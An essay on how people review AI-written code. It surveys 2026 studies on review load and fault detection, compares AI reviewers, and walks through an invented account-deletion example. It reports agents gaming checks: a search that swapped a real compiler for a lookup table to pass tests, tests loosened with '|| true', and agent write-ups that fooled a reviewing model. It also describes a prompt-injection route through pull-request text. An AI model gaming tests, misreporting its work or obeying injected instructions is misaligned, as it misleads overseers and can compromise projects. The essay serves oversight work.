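Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so people have to judge the code itself or trust whatever checks they have. Most teams do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges them into the project. Coding agents have made pull requests much faster to write, but people still have to read them.

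*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that sells business software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers cautiously estimate that using AI accounts for a rise to about 1.5 times. By April 2026, the company had marked about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

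The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, and the reviews changed. The shares below are approximate.

| Pull requests that received | Before (%) | By April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
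| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 50 |
| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

If these shares cover the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each one probably got less attention than before.

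None of this caused a visible drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-authored changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues caution that their measures would miss a security hole nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change later. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with many new projects and no spending limits on AI tools.

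Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects that had started using AI reviewers. In projects that adopted them gradually, the time to a decision per thousand lines of code eventually fell by 2.5 days from 8.5. In projects that moved quickly to AI agents, it fell by 4.5 days from 10.4. Projects that had used earlier, simpler AI reviewers on nearly every pull request saw no significant change.

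The faster decisions did not come with better reviews, though the study measured quality only by warning signs in the process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. At least one such sign appeared in 69 to 76 per cent of human-only reviews and 78 to 94 per cent of reviews involving AI. Most of the difference came from reliance on one reviewer, which is almost unavoidable if a project runs the same AI reviewer on everything. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether more bugs got through.

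People's responses after an agent had looked at the code are more worrying. In reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the code in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, and a person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

### How well do people find the faults?

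Few experiments have measured how many faults people catch in AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Whether they were told that a person or an AI had written the revision made no clear difference.

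Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. Three of the pieces contained two to four deliberate bugs each. Some engineers left no comments even on those, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study. They didn't report how many bugs people found, because they were studying opinions of the code. Engineers gave the same ratings whether or not the author had disclosed using AI, but they rated identical code higher when it came from a senior author.

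Knowing that a model wrote the code may help people check and repair it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 participants were bad at recognising machine-written code. When the researchers told them which code was machine-written, they searched and checked more, and repaired the code better.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60 per cent longer looking at the labelled parts when the code was complex. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length as on unlabelled code, which the researchers take to mean that participants read no more thoroughly. The code contained deliberate faults, but the researchers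 didn't count how many the participants found, so the extra time is a hopeful sign at best. An earlier study they cite did find that people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more of the bugs.

Warnings don't always work, however. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment with 76 people in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure way of scrambling data. Participants relied on ChatGPT too much even after the researchers warned them. In another experiment, 47 people using an early code-writing model produced less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Other studies found little difference or an improvement, so the effect seems to depend on the task. All of these participants were writing code with a model's help rather than reviewing a finished change.

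Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1 per cent of 239 practitioners said they required more evidence for AI-authored pull requests. If some doubt remained, 43.9 per cent said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4 per cent for a human-authored one. The company's records partly support this. AI-authored pull requests got about 9 per cent more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging. But there were so many more AI-authored pull requests that reviews with comments still became rarer overall. Reviewers probably can't be as strict as they intend when their queue has doubled in length.

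*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reviewers may also be too easily satisfied with agents' pull requests. To measure how often agents rewrite functions that a project already has, the researchers compared every new function in each pull request with every existing one and kept the highest similarity score. The average was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people. Duplicated code matters because someone who fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other. Yet reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than their comments on people's.

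Andrea Griffiths, in GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, takes this to mean that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, which is more than the data show. A general-purpose program classified the emotions in the comments, and it also scored agents' pull requests higher on sadness. The duplication figures come from one project, and the researchers didn't check whether reviewers were more cheerful about the changes with the most duplication. People may simply be less inclined to get angry at a machine. The study does show that duplication could build up without reviewers objecting much.

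People can find serious problems when they have the time. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed their tests. But those maintainers had agreed to review a limited set of patches carefully, and most teams don't review code that way.

### Must people understand all the code?

One view is that people must understand the code, at least when mistakes would be serious. Its supporters argue that it isn't enough to look at the results and have an agent fix whatever goes wrong, because each round of correction removes only the faults that the tests or other checks reveal. An agent that keeps changing the program until the checks pass may also end up exploiting whatever they miss.

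The argument is strongest for research, because experiments don't come with an automatic checker that has the right answers, as programming contests do. Suppose a team uses agents to compare ways of training a model, and a bug in the scoring makes one method look better than it is. The tests pass because they only check that data flows through the program. Researchers would probably investigate a disappointing result, but they have less reason to question a good one, so bugs that inflate a method's results are more likely to survive.

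Bowkis and colleagues apply this to alignment research in *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*. They argue that in most fields, later work or the finished system's behaviour exposes earlier mistakes. But a mistaken assessment that an AI system is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone discovers the mistake, and by then the harm could be catastrophic.

The opposite view is that people should spend their time on specifications, on the background information a model needs and on automatic checks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a series of steps towards this. At his third step, a reviewer who finds a problem asks what information the model lacked and how to supply it next time, instead of asking whether someone read the code. Cherny says Anthropic is at this step and moving towards the fourth. He still relies on automated review and on sandboxes, which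 limit what a program can affect, and warns teams to build up trust in these before they automate more.

With this approach, one engineer oversaw the move of 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the language Rust in 11 days. Reading it all in that time would require a pace of about 34 lines a minute without sleep, so the engineer's confidence in the result can't have come from reading every line.

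A port is also the best case for working this way, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. If the two give different results, someone can investigate, whereas a new feature has no old program to compare it with. The Bun port is therefore good evidence that agents can rewrite an existing program on a large scale, but weak evidence that people can stop reading new code.

The evidence supports the argument against relying on correction alone. In SpecBench, after repeated attempts, the search discarded a real compiler in favour of a lookup table that scored better on the visible tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews BaxBench, a benchmark where attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. In another benchmark, SusVibes, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request had hinted at the vulnerability. A team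 that checked only whether these programs worked would have found nothing to correct.

But this doesn't show that reading the code solves the problem. Developers accepted more wrong revisions as the code became more complex, and understanding matters most in complex code. An automated attack may find a hole that ten reviewers missed. At the company that doubled its output, the rate of reverted changes stayed flat, which gives the other side some support, but reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed.

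Whether correcting mistakes afterwards is enough seems to depend on whether someone will notice them and can undo the damage. If an agent puts a button in the wrong place, a user will complain and someone can move it. Bugs in a safety experiment or a payment system may never be noticed, or may be noticed too late. It makes sense to read that code closely and other code much less closely.

GitHub's guide suggests a similar approach for a ten-minute review. The reviewer looks first for changes to the tests, then for new functions that duplicate old ones. The longest step, about three minutes, is following the most important logic from input to output. This focuses the reviewer on the code where a mistake would matter most, though it falls far short of understanding the whole change.

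### When another model does the reviewing

An AI reviewer will miss faults if it reports only the ones it rates most likely. But if it reports every possible fault, people will waste time on false alarms and soon stop reading its reports. OpenAI's account of verifying code at scale describes this tradeoff, and OpenAI accepts some missed faults to keep its reviewer's false alarms low.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let p be the chance that a warning is right, c the time it takes to check and B the time saved by catching a real fault. Reporting the warning is worthwhile if

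p × B > c.

If checking a warning takes 10 minutes and a missed fault wastes 8 hours, the reviewer should report any suspected fault with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being real. But then as many as 49 out of 50 warnings could be wrong, and few developers would keep checking them, so the practical threshold for ordinary code is much higher. In code that moves money or deletes data, a missed fault can do so much harm that a team might want the doubtful warnings as well, perhaps in a separate list that someone has time to go through.

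GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt was good at telling correct contest programs from faulty ones, but those programs were short and came with clear requirements. An older system did much worse on everyday code. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes a study in which 17 professional developers used it to look for security problems in their own companies' code. Only 18 per cent of its warnings and 25 per cent of its suggested fixes were useful without significant problems.

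*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function estimated an interest rate between two known rates by drawing a straight line between them, but the convention was to draw the line between their logarithms. Halfway between 1 and 4 per cent, the function's method gives 2.5 per cent and the conventional method gives 2. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised an unrelated concern about whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct.

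The reviewer's detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the functions in that test. The reviewer did well when the arithmetic looked odd, as when a function charged a single rate of tax instead of using tax bands. Where the reviewer failed, nothing in the code showed which convention the user needed, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. The experiments were small, and Claude designed and ran them, so the exact rates mean little.

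An AI reviewer shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the code when both lack the same fact. A model from another company may have learned the convention, and the results depended partly on which company's model reviewed the code. But if only one firm's accountants know the convention, no outside model can know it until someone writes it down.

A reviewer can also share the author's habits. A second copy of the same model will probably approve the author's reading of a request, and a different model may well do the same. It seems better to ask the reviewer to list possible readings of the request before it sees the code than to ask whether the code is right, since the code already suggests one reading.

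An explanation from the model that wrote the code can also mislead the reviewer. Ryan Greenblatt has described agents whose write-ups fooled the model reviewing their work. A team can reduce this risk by giving the AI reviewer the user's request, the code and the test results, but not the coding model's summary. The reviewer can check the summary against the evidence later.

### What a check has to cover

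Reviewers and tools are good at different parts of checking code. A tool can collect evidence from thousands of lines, which would tire a reviewer, but it can't check the code against what the user wanted if nobody wrote that down.

| What to check | What a tool can prepare | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the model made where the request was silent | Inputs on which other choices give different outputs | Which output is right |
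| Changes to tests and specifications | A list of removed, skipped or loosened checks | Whether each change was justified |
| Effects outside the task | A record of the files, data and services that the program touched | Whether the task required them |
| Properties that no test states | Simulated attacks, timings and searches for duplicated code | Which properties matter for this program |
| The agent's report | Each claim beside the logged result that supports or contradicts it | Whether the remaining claims need new evidence |

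When users and reviewers check choices about what code should do, they should see examples before the code. In the TiCoder study, people chose correctly far more often when they could accept or reject sample outputs. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes keeping such choices as executable records that a computer can check again later. This could prevent a common problem where later edits quietly change a rule the user chose. For example, if a user has said that every copy of a repeated number should be removed, the next agent to edit the function wouldn't have to guess the rule, and running the record as a test would show whether the agent had changed it.

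The original prompt should also stay with the code. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt during their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Without it, a reviewer can't tell from the program's behavior what the user did not specify.

Changes to tests are among the easiest things for a tool to find. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to look for deleted or skipped tests and for reductions in how much of the code the tests must cover. It also mentions adding `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command report success even if the tests fail. A person still has to review these changes, because deleting a test is right if the user asked to remove the feature it tests. If an agent claims to have fixed a bug, the guide recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code, because a test that passed before the fix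 doesn't show that the agent fixed anything.

Effects outside the task are harder to see, because they may happen in places where the reviewer has no reason to look. One example in the guide is an automated job that puts text from a pull request into a model's prompt and runs whatever commands the model produces. If the job has permission to change the project, an outsider could change it by writing a pull request that contains instructions for the model. A reviewer who checks only whether the job usually gives a helpful answer would miss this. A trial run in a sandbox can record what the program touched, but not what it would do only on another day or with other data.

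Reviewers need their experience most when they check properties that no test covers. A security tool can look for known kinds of attack, but someone has to specify that support staff must not see medical notes, or that a report has to finish before the office opens. A tool can often check these requirements once they are stated. A new requirement may therefore be the most valuable thing a reviewer can write, because it will apply to every later version, whereas a correction to one line may disappear in the next rewrite.

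To check the agent's report, people need a record to compare it with. *Between the Commits* (2026) provides an unusually complete one for a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote without any human-written code or tests. The record covers 678 instructions over 25 sessions and includes both the conversations and the code changes. The paper also provides a scheme for classifying how reliable Claude's responses were. With a record like this, a tool can check a claim such as "all tests pass" by finding the last test run and confirming that the code hasn't changed since. No single log entry can confirm a claim such as "this is ready for customers", so a person has to ask what the agent bases it on.

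An explanation from the agent that wrote the code can guide a reviewer, but it isn't independent evidence. Reviewers also need someone to take responsibility for the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3 per cent said unclear ownership was a reason to pause an AI-authored pull request, twice the share for human-authored ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also surveyed 239 practitioners, lists safeguards they proposed, including sending each change to whoever is responsible for that part of the code and asking for evidence that suits the risk.

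### An illustration: deleting inactive accounts

The following example is invented. A manager asks an agent to "delete accounts inactive for a year". The agent writes this Python code, with a missing login date replaced by `EPOCH`, which stands for 1 January 1970:

```python
cutoff = now - timedelta(days=365)

for account in accounts:
    last = account.last_login or EPOCH
    if last < cutoff:
        db.delete(account, cascade=True)
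```

The agent also writes a test with two accounts. One customer logged in yesterday, and the other logged in two years ago and hasn't used the service since. The program keeps the first account and deletes the second, so the test passes, but it would also pass if the program followed almost any other reading of the request.

The code reflects several choices that the manager didn't mention. It counts only logging in as activity and treats a year as 365 days. It makes no exception for paying customers, and gives nobody a warning or a chance to recover their account. A tool could turn these choices into cases for the manager to judge. Suppose the program runs at noon on 1 March 2028.

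| Account | What this code does | What the manager might want |
|---|---|---|
| Last login two years ago, but the customer's phone app has used the account every day since | Deletes it | Keep it, because the customer is still using it |
| Created yesterday, with no login yet | Deletes it | Keep it, because it is only a day old |
| Last login two years ago, but the customer still pays every month | Deletes it | Keep it, or contact the customer first |
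| Last login on the morning of 2 March 2027, with no use since | Deletes it, because more than 365 days have passed | Keep it until 2 March 2028, because 2028 is a leap year |
| Unused for two years, but it owns a folder that colleagues use every day | Deletes the account and everything the database links to it | Move the folder to someone else first |

The manager can answer these questions without reading Python. The leap-year case may not matter to them, so a good tool would put it last. The new account matters a great deal and would be easy to miss in the code. That customer has never logged in, so `account.last_login` is empty and the program behaves as if they had last logged in on 1 January 1970.

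The reviewer must read the line that handles a missing date, the comparison with the cutoff and the line that deletes, because these determine who loses an account and what is deleted with it. `cascade=True` means that deleting an account also deletes linked records, but the line doesn't show which ones. To find out, the reviewer has to read the database's rules, even though the agent didn't change them and they don't appear in the pull request. The reviewer also needs to check where the program gets its list of accounts, in case it includes administrators or accounts that the company must keep for legal reasons, and whether the program will run once or every night.

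Before the real run, a tool can list the accounts the program would delete and count how many are new, paying or linked to shared files. It can then run the program on a copy of the database and report everything that changed. If the manager expected to lose about 200 accounts and the list has 9,000, someone should find out why. If the agent's report includes a test on a copy, the log should contain a record of that run.

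A formal specification would need the same care. A program that deletes every account would satisfy "After the run, no account inactive for a year remains," even though that condition sounds faithful to the request. The specification must also require every other account to stay unchanged, and it must define "inactive" the way the manager chose.

The team could also make mistakes easier to correct by having the program disable the accounts, send each customer a message and wait 30 days before deleting the data. A customer who lost access by mistake could then complain while the data still existed. The reviewer would still have to read the line that deletes the data, because the customer may never see the message.
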